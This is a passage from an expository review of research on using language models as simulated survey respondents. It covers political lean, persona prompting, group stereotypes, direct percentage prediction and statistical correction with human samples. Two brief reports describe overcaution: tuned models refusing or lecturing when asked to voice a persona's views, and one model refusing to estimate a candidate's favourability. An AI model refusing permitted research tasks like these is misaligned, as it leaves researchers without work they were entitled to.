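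The order of the options made almost no difference to the size of a much newer model's errors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played members of the public and answered questions about environmental policy and low birth rates. Its answers differed from the population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 in random order. The answers also weren't spread too evenly across the options. On a question about housing, 98.8% of the simulated people put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents. The study tested personas rather than default answers, but it shows that a model's answers can be very far from the public's for reasons other than the order of the options.

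### Political tests with the order averaged out

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, applied the sceptics' correction to a political test. They gave the Political Compass statements to eight tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered under 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and other features. The researchers reversed the order of the answers, the labels, or both, and averaged the results to cancel out preferences for a label or position.

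They worked out how much the correction matters by reconstructing the test's scoring rules. In the usual order, a model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", scores +4.36 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). It would look clearly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say. After averaging, it scores 0 on both scales.

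After averaging, most of the eight models still leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. The smallest did not, and its scores were exactly those the design produces for a model that ignores content. Larger models tended to be further from the centre, as expected if they respond better to the statements. These results are strong evidence that the lean is not just a preference for a letter or a place in the list. They do not show that the models match American liberals, because the centre of the Political Compass is not the position of the average American. The language, the wording of the instruction and the answer format also moved the scores considerably.

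Averaging over answer orders also leaves some response habits in place. As Debevc and colleagues point out, a model that always agrees will still agree when "Agree" moves to another position, so its score will depend on how many statements are left-wing. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the opposite habit in two models that answered questions from Swiss referendums. The models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones.

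The type of question mattered for the other models too. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, they agreed most with two centrist parties. Barmettler concludes that the leftward lean may not extend beyond abstract questionnaires. Aldahoul and colleagues' models also looked more moderate when they voted on bills in Congress. These results limit what we can infer from a survey about a model's behaviour elsewhere, but they don't contradict the finding that models answer surveys like liberals.

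### Random errors and the Democratic side

The main reply to Boelaert and colleagues is that errors in random directions should largely cancel out over many questions. A model with only machine bias would be too liberal on some of the 46 questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and too conservative on others. It would usually end up near the middle of the electorate, but all 41 models landed on the Democratic side.

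The number of models tested supports this reply less than it seems to, because the 41 models are not independent. They learn from similar text and sometimes from one another's output, so they may share the same accidental errors. The stronger evidence is that a typical model, taken alone, gave the liberal answer to about 82% of the questions.

Boelaert and colleagues may still be right about machine bias on the four questions they studied. Three of the four have no obvious liberal answer, and the models were imitating particular groups rather than giving default answers. A model could err unpredictably on happiness and trust and still be consistently liberal on health care and climate policy. The direction of the bias varies even on political subjects, since text-davinci-003 matched conservatives on religion and Mistral Large was conservative on policing. But four questions are too few to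 establish that the direction is random in general.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a model's alignment scores once a researcher has averaged its answers over every order.

| Explanation | Liberals and conservatives with equally even answers | Across many political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Letter habits and even answers | The model scores the same with both | No difference on any topic |
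| Machine bias | Either group may score higher | Liberals ahead on about half of topics |
| Liberal lean | Liberals score higher | Liberals ahead on most topics |

To test these predictions, a researcher could choose survey questions on which liberals and conservatives favour opposite sides, but a model that spreads its answers evenly scores the same with both groups. Choosing questions on which the two groups are equally divided, as measured by entropy, would not quite ensure equal scores, because entropy ignores the order of the answers. For example, the distributions 50/30/10/10 and 10/50/30/10 have the same entropy, but the evenly spread model scores 0.77 with the first and 0.87 with the second.

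The questions should cover many topics, and agreeing should be the liberal answer to about half of the questions, so that a habit of agreeing or refusing does not look like a political lean. The researcher would ask current models each question with the answer options in every order, and compare the models' full distributions and most likely answers with those of the two groups. Debevc and colleagues averaged over orders but had no human groups for comparison, while Aldahoul and colleagues had 60,000 voters but only one answer from each model per question. OpinionQA already contains suitable human answers, so the test would require no new survey, and the researcher could read the probability of every answer letter from open-weight models.

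## Asking a model to play individual survey respondents

Some researchers think a liberal default doesn't have to matter, because a pollster can tell a model whom to imitate. If a model can answer as a retired farmer in Iowa and as a young nurse in Atlanta, the combined answers of a few thousand such personas, in the right proportions, should match those of the American public. In the OpinionQA steering test, naming a group improved the match only modestly, but each prompt gave the model just one trait. Other tests give more traits for each person, usually four to ten.

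### One model with many biases

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the first extensive case for this approach, using OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with little training beyond predicting text. They argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, because it has learned from people who disagree. A prompt that describes a conservative brings out different associations between ideas and attitudes than one that describes a liberal. They use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately these associations match those found in real groups of people.

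They set four minimum criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to use an answer to infer the traits described in the prompt. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt. The relationships between ideas, traits and behaviour in the model's answers should match those in human data. The researchers asked for repeated support from different surveys, measures and groups rather than setting numerical thresholds. They did not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual.

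Their method, silicon sampling, is meant to correct for the fact that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. The share of a population that holds an opinion depends on two things:

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

Here P(*B*) is the share of people with background *B*, P(*V* | *B*) is the share of those people who hold opinion *V*, and the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives support a policy, and a model has learned this correctly. If 70% of the writers it imitates by default are liberal and the rest are conservative, its answers will show 62% support. If a researcher prompts it with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, its answers will show 50%, which is right for an evenly divided population. Silicon sampling takes P(*B*) from a real survey, but P(*V* | *B*) still comes from the model, and the method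 fails if those shares are wrong.

Argyle and colleagues created one synthetic respondent for each participant in several surveys, including the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave GPT-3 a short first-person backstory for each respondent, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and GPT-3 continued the text. In one study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Responding as a conservative, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then showed 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people, who guessed that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

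Argyle and colleagues' other two studies covered voting and the relationships between survey answers. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers of these synthetic respondents had a correlation above 0.90 with those of the people they imitated. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could confidently use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for human participants.

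### Seven policy questions

Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, extended the approach to policy. They took seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. To make the test harder, they looked for questions on which age or gender mattered a good deal and ideology relatively little. In each prompt, they gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a person's ideology, age range, gender and race (white or non-white), and asked for a letter to the editor from that person, preceded by a score for the person's position. They collected 100 replies for each of 80 combinations of traits on each question, or 56,000 in all, for about $18.

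The table compares the average answers of five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, with those of their synthetic counterparts.

| Question | Correlation across the five groups | Average error in a group's mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all abortions | 0.98 | 6% |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | 10% or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 0.93 | 38% |
| Improve background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29% |
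| Increase fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23% |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31% |

A high correlation means that the synthetic averages rise and fall with the real ones, even if they are too high or too low. On the police question, GPT-3.5 put the groups in the right order but greatly exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel. On background checks and drug imports, it produced a sudden jump between liberals and conservatives where real opinion changes gradually.

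The model did much worse on differences by age, gender and race. Older Americans feel considerably safer around the police than younger ones, and younger Americans are more likely to oppose fossil fuel production, but the synthetic respondents showed neither pattern. On banning abortion, their gap between men and women was about half as large as the gap between ideological groups, which is far larger than the real gap between men and women.

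### Correct averages and wrong relationships

A group of political scientists tested ChatGPT more thoroughly in 2023, with personas copied from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each persona included ideology, party, age, race, gender, education, income and a few other traits. They had ChatGPT answer 30 times as each person, rating groups such as Democrats, Muslims and conservatives from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For the 11 groups in the main analysis, ChatGPT's average ratings were always within one standard deviation of the human averages, and it ranked the groups in roughly the same order as the respondents did.

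One standard deviation is a generous margin when people's ratings differ widely, and the results were worse within the parties. Synthetic Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. The political scientists also used regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one trait when the others stay the same. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human one. About a third of those estimates, or about 15% of the total, showed a relationship in the opposite direction.

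An average can be accurate despite such errors because mistakes about different groups cancel out. In this invented example, half the population is younger and half is older, and the figures are the percentages who support a policy.

| | Younger people | Older people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model that exaggerates the difference | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Model that reverses the difference | 40 | 60 | 50 |

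Both models would pass a test based only on the combined answers of all respondents. But one makes the age gap four times too large, and a campaign that relied on the other would target the wrong voters.

The same thing happens with real policy questions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) gave models personas based on 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and asked for each person's position on 30 policies. The study is still a draft, and its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables include about 30. The table below gives the median error for five of the models, in percentage points of support for a policy.

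| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

Among the models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest errors for the public and one of the largest for Republicans. The draft also reports average errors for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Weighted by the size of each party group, they come to about 21 points, compared with 10 points for everyone together, so about half of the error disappears when the groups are combined.

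Sun and colleagues unintentionally provided another reason to be wary of accurate totals. A model can apparently get an election total about right even when its personas don't combine traits the way real people do. They drew each of eight traits separately from its distribution in the 2020 election study's sample, rather than copying whole respondents, which can produce unlikely people such as an extremely conservative strong Democrat. GPT-3.5 still gave Joe Biden an average of 57.4% of the two-party vote in ten trials, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas with the real combinations of traits did slightly worse, at 55.6%.

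### Too little disagreement

Synthetic respondents with the same traits also agree with one another too much. One of ten further questions that Sun and colleagues tested was how much climate change is currently affecting severe weather or temperature patterns in the United States. These are the answers for men:

| Answer | Real men (%) | Synthetic men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.7 | 0.7 |
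| A little | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| A moderate amount | 19.3 | 53.0 |
| A lot | 18.2 | 7.9 |
| A great deal | 34.4 | 22.5 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer is 3.5 for real men and 3.4 for synthetic men. But 53% of the synthetic men chose the middle answer, compared with 19% of real men, and hardly any synthetic men said "not at all". The entropy of the answers is 2.2 bits for real men and 1.7 bits for synthetic men. The synthetic men's alignment score with real men is 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 that a model would get by choosing answers at random.

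The lost variety can mislead researchers who use synthetic data to plan a survey. In the 2023 test of ChatGPT, the political scientists calculated how many people a survey would need for a 99% chance of detecting that partisans' preference for their own party had grown since 2012. The answer was only 33 people based on ChatGPT's responses, but nearly ten times as many based on the human data. ChatGPT's figure was lower because its responses overstated the change and varied only about half as much as people's did.

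A likely explanation is that a model gives the answer that seems typical of a persona, while a real person often gives an untypical one. Suchecki and Florès tested this in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They gave GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each person's traits and personal values, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own. The traits and values accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. On the same human scale, the figures were 47% for GPT-5 mini and 62% for Gemini.

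The models' answers correlated only weakly, at 0.26 to 0.28, with those of the individuals they were imitating. People with the same profile disagree, so even predicting the exact average answer for every profile would achieve a correlation of only about 0.44, the best possible result. The models' answers correlated more strongly with those averages, at 0.55 and 0.59. This helps explain how synthetic samples can reproduce differences between broad groups and still fail to represent the people in them.

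Running the same personas repeatedly did little to restore the missing variety. In Suchecki and Florès's test, the repeated answers varied only 12% as much as answers from people with the same profile. Thousands of personas may therefore add little more than many copies of a few typical answers, and a researcher who only needs a group's percentages could ask the model for them directly. Their data are European, but they also describe a 2026 test by Kumagae and Kaneko on two American surveys. None of the six models tested produced the full range of answer combinations that people gave. In the main version of the test, the models did worse than a method that picked each answer at random, in proportion to how often people gave it.

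### Party stereotypes and smaller groups

Models rely on party more than on any other trait when they predict an American's opinions. Shor and colleagues found this on every issue they analysed, and concluded that the models' answers were generally stereotypes of each party's positions. Sun and colleagues found an extreme case in the 2020 presidential vote, where 99.96% of the Democrats GPT-3.5 simulated voted for Biden and 99.22% of the Republicans voted for Trump.

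Party predicts many opinions well, so a model that relies on it will often be right. The best model in Shor and colleagues' study, Claude 3 Haiku, correctly predicted 72% of individual answers. Going by their figures, always giving the majority answer would have been right about 57% of the time. But party stereotypes don't help a model predict the answers of people who belong to neither party. In Sun and colleagues' study, 93% of synthetic independents wanted to keep the rules for buying a gun about the same, compared with 45% of real independents.

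Stereotypes should also fail for people whose traits predict opposing views, such as Black Republicans. This matters commercially because synthetic respondents are sold partly as substitutes for people who are hard to reach. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse on rare groups, but their figures support this only in part. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 30 for all Republicans. However, it correctly identified which side of an issue the majority took only 50% of the time for Black Republicans, no better than chance, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The sample included only 121 Black Republicans, so their real opinions are uncertain too.

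The evidence on Black Americans as a whole is clearer. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared synthetic answers with those of 1,500 adults whom the polling firm Verasight surveyed in June 2025. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study's personas included ideology, party, state and six other traits. With the most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, 60% of the synthetic public disapproved of Trump's performance as president, compared with 55% of the real public. Among Black Americans, the figures were 85% and 70%.

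On some questions, the model reverses a difference between groups. In the 2020 election study, 57% of Black respondents and 70% of white respondents said gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to marry. In Sun and colleagues' synthetic sample, the figures were 96% and 77%. GPT-3.5 seems to have treated Black Americans as uniformly liberal because most of them vote for Democrats. The researchers suspect another cause, that training to avoid harmful statements affects some groups' answers more than others.

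### The same person described in a different order

The order of the details in a persona, such as whether age or party comes first, should not change a model's answers. Shor and colleagues tested this by putting the details of 200 respondents' personas in 100 random orders, keeping the wording and facts the same, and having GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 30 policy questions each time. On 13 of the questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were at least ten percentage points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

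These ranges overstate the typical effect because they compare the two most extreme results out of 100. On most questions, the standard deviation was about two points. Some of that variation could occur without reordering the details if the model chose its answers partly at random. Running the survey 100 times with the details in one fixed order would measure how much. Even so, a pollster who runs a synthetic survey once can't tell whether the result is one of the extreme ones.

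Researchers make many choices besides the order of details. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varies four others: the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the number of demographic details, and how the model receives the answer scales. Companies can also change a model without the researcher's involvement. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT in 2023 ran the same prompt in April and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. In July, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler. Results from a human survey can also change between April and July, but that may be because public opinion changed.

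### When the liberal default returns

If personas fully replaced a model's default opinions, synthetic Republicans would be as conservative as real ones. The table shows what percentage chose the more liberal answer to six of the questions that Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5.

| Position | Real Democrats | Synthetic Democrats | Real Republicans | Synthetic Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing racial diversity makes the country better | 73 | 100 | 38 | 72 |
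| Allow refugees to come to the US | 74 | 98 | 35 | 59 |
| Spend more to help people pay for health insurance | 79 | 99 | 30 | 43 |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 86 | 100 | 51 | 40 |
| Reduce income differences between rich and poor | 70 | 92 | 20 | 10 |
| Make it harder to buy a gun | 78 | 79 | 24 | 7 |

On diversity, refugees and health insurance, the synthetic Republicans were well to the left of real ones, even though their personas stated their party and ideology. On marriage, income and guns, they were too conservative, as one would expect from a party stereotype. The two errors need different remedies, because more detail about a person's politics might correct a liberal default but make a stereotype worse.

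Sun and colleagues attribute the lopsided answers on sensitive subjects to OpenAI's training against harmful content. A model trained this way might avoid answering that diversity makes the country worse, whichever respondent it is playing. This would also explain why the liberal lean was strongest on race and refugees and absent on guns, but the study did not compare GPT-3.5 with a version without that training.

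A model's default views affect its answers more when the persona leaves out politics. In the 2023 test of ChatGPT, prompts with only political traits worked about as well as the full personas. Prompts with only demographic traits led to much larger errors in the ratings of parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. According to Suchecki and Florès, a 2026 study by Sen and colleagues of the 2024 presidential vote also found that adding attitudes such as party and ideology to a persona improved the results more than anything else.

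Other results suggest that these larger errors are often liberal ones. When the political scientists asked ChatGPT to answer as an "average" citizen, its ratings were closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans'. Aldahoul and colleagues told 41 models only to be a US voter, and all 41 gave answers on the Democratic side. Without details about a person's politics, a model seems to lean left by default.

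The default can also return when a researcher lets the model invent the personas. Silicon sampling works only if P(*B*) comes from a real population. Maya, the software engineer whom ChatGPT imagined for Martin, had a liberal position on the General Social Survey. If a model invented a thousand people and 70% of them were liberals, as in the example above, the poll would lean liberal even if each answered exactly as a real person with that background would. One persona is not enough to estimate the size of this effect, but personas written by a model need checking against census and survey figures before anyone uses their answers.

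### Base models as respondents

Argyle and colleagues got their results from a model with little tuning, while most of the disappointing results come from tuned assistants. Tuning narrows a model's answers and often moves them to the left, so base models might make better respondents. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, using the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Four of the researchers had also worked on *Out of One, Many*.

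In the first test, each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a Republican who disliked Democrats, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. The base models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the tuned models. A third of the prompts described someone who disliked the group, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models'. The tuned models often refused, lectured the user or answered as an AI assistant instead. But when the groups were political parties, the two kinds of model matched the prompt almost equally often.

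The second test repeated the task of describing Democrats and Republicans in four words, using personas based on 1,322 real people. The tuned models followed instructions better and mentioned social groups about as often as people did, while the base models mentioned them too often. The tuned models' words also made it easier to tell which party the imaginary writer supported, as human writers' words do. But the tuned models were too positive and not extreme enough. People and base models both described Republicans in negative terms more often than they did Democrats, and the tuned models largely removed this difference.

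Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for all purposes. Their tests cover feelings about groups rather than opinions on policy, so they don't show whether a base model would avoid the liberal answers that GPT-3.5 gave when playing a Republican. The tests do suggest that researchers studying prejudice or hostility between parties should first check that the model will express it.

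### New issues and newer models

Personas work best on subjects that people were already debating when the model was trained. The seventh question in Sanders and colleagues' study was whether the United States should stay out of the war after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, predicted that very liberal Americans would oppose involvement, in line with the left's opposition to earlier wars such as the invasion of Iraq, but Americans of all ideologies widely supported involvement at the time.

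Morris found a similar failure on a less familiar subject, a proposal to limit cities' power to restrict the building of dense housing.

| Answer | Real respondents (%) | Synthetic respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28 | 59 |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43 | 41 |
| Don't know or not sure | 29 | 0 |

The synthetic public favoured the change, but the real public did not. Excluding unsure respondents does not remove the error, because only 39% of the real respondents with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. Nobody in the synthetic sample was unsure, although the persona prompt offered that answer. Real people often have no opinion on a new proposal, and pollsters need to hear from them to know whether an issue has caught on.

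Morris also tried putting 50 real people's traits and answers in the prompt as examples, but this raised the average error on the main questions from 4 to 6 percentage points. Human answers may still be useful in other ways, such as for statistically correcting the model's responses afterward.

Newer models have not clearly solved these problems. In Morris's tests, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. In Shor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini predicted 70.5% of individual answers correctly, compared with 69.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 mini rated its confidence as high for 89% of its answers, but only 72% of those were right. Many of the newer models in these tests are small, cheap versions, and a larger model might do better. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on a national population that researchers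 have seldom studied, using a faster and a slower method of creating synthetic respondents. Both samples still differed meaningfully from the human ones.

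## Asking a model for the percentages, and correcting its errors with human answers

A researcher who wants a percentage can ask the model for it in one request instead of simulating thousands of personas. The model's own lean need not distort the answer. A base model's training text includes news reports on polls, arguments from both sides and each side's complaints about the other, so the model can learn roughly how many people hold each view, and it can keep that knowledge after tuning.

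The answers a model gives often differ from those it predicts. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models answer as people from the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They read the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then asked the same models to state a percentage for each option. On average, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one the model was most likely to choose on 37% of questions.

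The stated percentages matched people's answers better than the letter probabilities did, with average alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 versus 0.77 to 0.80. Most of the advantage came from matching the spread of people's answers more closely. When Liu and colleagues compared only the top answers, neither method was clearly better at finding the one that most people chose.

Stated percentages tend to be more even than people's answers, so they can also score well just because a population's answers are evenly spread. When the prompt named no country, the percentages from Olmo 3.1 32B matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one other population. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be close to an even spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect with letter probabilities, so stated percentages also have to match a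 population better than an even spread does before they count as evidence of knowledge.

GPT-4 was most accurate when it stated percentages in tests that Meister and colleagues ran on contentious Pew questions, international survey questions and book ratings. Its average error, measured as total variation, was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.55 when the researchers read its probabilities for each answer letter. An even spread across the answer options would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 seems fairly well informed when it states percentages, even though its letter probabilities are much less accurate than an even spread.

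*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for most general-purpose models on a wider set of behavioural tasks. The main exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated people's answers but last when it stated the percentages.

### Predictions for liberals and conservatives

Gong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on American policy questions. For each of 1,680 question-and-group pairs, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a random member of the group, and also predicted the group's percentages in a single reply. The prediction was closer to the human distribution than the 20 answers were in 77.3% of cases. Its mean was closer to the human mean in 72.7% of cases, and on average it was closer by about a tenth of the answer scale.

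Direct prediction also restored most of the spread that synthetic respondents lose. The standard deviation of the persona answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of the human answers, often because all 20 persona answers were identical. The predicted percentages had a standard deviation 0.04 higher than the human one. Personas sometimes did better when a group was nearly unanimous, because giving the same answer every time is then almost right.

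The predictions were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals. Gong and colleagues used regression to estimate how the error in the mean changed with ideology, with question, race, gender and prompt held constant. Moderates are the baseline. Means run from 0 to 1, so on a yes-or-no question 0.065 equals 6.5 percentage points. The last column is a rough calculation from the study's overall average error of 0.147.

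| Group | Error in the mean compared with moderates | Approximate average error |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | +0.065 | 0.19 |
| Conservative | +0.046 | 0.17 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.12 |
| Liberal | +0.008 | 0.13 |
| Very liberal | +0.013 | 0.13 |

These coefficients measure the size of the errors but not their direction. GPT-4o-mini predicted conservative opinion less accurately, but it could have made conservatives either too liberal or too conservative, so the results don't show that its predictions leaned liberal. Race and gender made almost no difference to the error in the mean.

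The study tested only one small model. The human survey also came out seven months before the model's training cutoff, so the training data may include some of the results.

### Harris and Trump in 2024

Predictions about politicians can be much less accurate. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five national polls with replies from nine model set-ups, some with web search. The replies were collected almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompt asked what percentages of voters would give a favourable or unfavourable opinion of a candidate in an exit poll.

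All nine models overstated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10% to 40%. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly between 5% and 10%. The predictions of his favourability were too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup, and too high compared with the other three polls.

With web access, some models changed their predictions more often, but they still overstated Harris's favourability. Many set-ups gave the same figure for several days in a row, which suggests that their predictions did not closely reflect the latest news.

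The comparison is not exact because the models predicted the answers of voters in November, while the polls interviewed adults, registered voters or likely voters between July and October. That difference could explain a gap of a few points, but not a prediction of 80%. Some models also refused to answer, so the nine may be the ones most likely to give a confident figure. Claude 3 Haiku answered about Trump but refused to about Harris.

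Parikh and colleagues think the pattern resembles a left-leaning error but warn against reading it as the models' own preference. A consistent liberal lean should also have lowered Trump's ratings, not just raised Harris's. The models had a decade of text about public reactions to Trump and far less about Harris as a presidential candidate, so their estimates for her may have been guesses. A lean might matter most when a model has little information about what the public thinks.

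### Newer models, measured in respondents

Models have improved since then. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and expressed their accuracy as a number of people. If *G* is a model's average squared error and *V* is the average squared error from asking one random person, the model is worth

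*r* = *V* ÷ *G* respondents

because the average answer of *r* random people has a squared error of *V* ÷ *r*. A model worth 50 respondents is about as accurate as a poll of 50 people.

On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the models' estimates were as accurate as polls of between 7 and 49 people. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best, at 49. Guessing that every option is equally popular was as accurate as polling about 5 people. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a poll of 49 people is typically off by 7 points and a poll of 7 people by 19.

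Errors on some questions are much larger than the averages suggest. On older surveys, where the best model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error. Without human answers, a pollster cannot tell whether the model will do as badly on a new question.

Asking a second model helps little, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys, barely more than the best one alone. Bang and colleagues did not measure whether the shared errors favoured liberals, but if the errors did, agreement among models would hide the liberal lean.

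The advantage of direct prediction over personas was also smaller with these models. With Claude Fable 5.2, a panel of sixteen personas was worth 22 respondents and direct prediction was worth 23. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16 and 20. The large gap Gong and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini may not apply to the best current models, though direct prediction still costs far less.

Larger models did better in this test, and *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found a similar trend in a more controlled experiment. Its researchers trained 85 models of the same design with different amounts of computing power. Predictions of opinion improved steadily with more computing power, but less reliably for populations that write little of the English text on the web.

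### Training a model on survey results

Researchers can also teach a model how groups answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups. They showed base models a question and the name of a group, then trained the models until the probabilities of the answer letters were close to the group's real percentages. A model trained this way can learn how much the members of a group disagree with each other, because it isn't taught a single correct answer.

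On Pew questions from surveys left out of the training, the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers fell by 32% to 46%, according to the paper, though its averages for the four models work out at 32% to 40%. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. An even spread across the answer options scored 0.178. Two samples of real people differed by 0.031, so the training closed less than half of the gap between the model's original score and that level. The improvement carried over to the General Social Survey and to groups absent from the training data, such as people aged 65 and over.

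The next table shows the distances for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, with each group. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Before training on surveys | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 |
| Conservative | 0.169 | 0.103 |
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Liberal | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 |

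The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. Suh and colleagues attribute the similar improvement across groups to their data, which had the same number of examples for every group. But Llama 2 7B was a base model and matched liberals poorly too, so the test doesn't show that such training would remove the lean of a tuned assistant.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, less encouraging test, in which models trained on SubPOP played individual respondents on two newer Pew questions. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The average answers were off by 45% and 33%, about the same as the 48% and 31% for models given only a description of each person. Training on how groups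 answer Pew questions had not made the models reliable on new questions, at least when they answered as individuals.

### What a lean does to a simulated poll

Suppose a pollster asks a model to answer as 10,000 personas, and 60% of them support a policy that 48% of the public support. The usual formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the poll appears to show that support is between 59% and 61%. That margin measures how much the result would change with another 10,000 personas from the same model. It doesn't include the 12-point skew, which every set of personas would share.

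The average squared error of such a poll has two parts:

average squared error = skew² + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the share of personas who support the policy and *N* is the number of personas. Only the second part shrinks as *N* grows. With 100 personas, the typical error is 13.0 points. With 10,000, it is still 12.0 points, even though the margin of error is one tenth as large.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) offers a way to avoid this false precision. The method uses existing human answers to choose how many simulated ones a researcher can use before the stated uncertainty becomes too small. The limit is lower for a less accurate model. This makes the margin of error more realistic, but it doesn't move the estimate any closer to the truth.

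### Correcting the poll with 500 interviews

To remove the skew, the pollster needs some real answers. Suppose the pollster interviews 500 randomly chosen people and also has the model predict each person's answer from their traits. The model predicts that 61% of them support the policy, but only 49% do. The model overstated support by 12 points in this sample, so the pollster subtracts 12 points from the 60% support among the personas and gets 48%.

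In general, the corrected estimate is the model's average prediction for the population plus the average difference between the human answers and the model's predictions:

corrected estimate = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1 ÷ *n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

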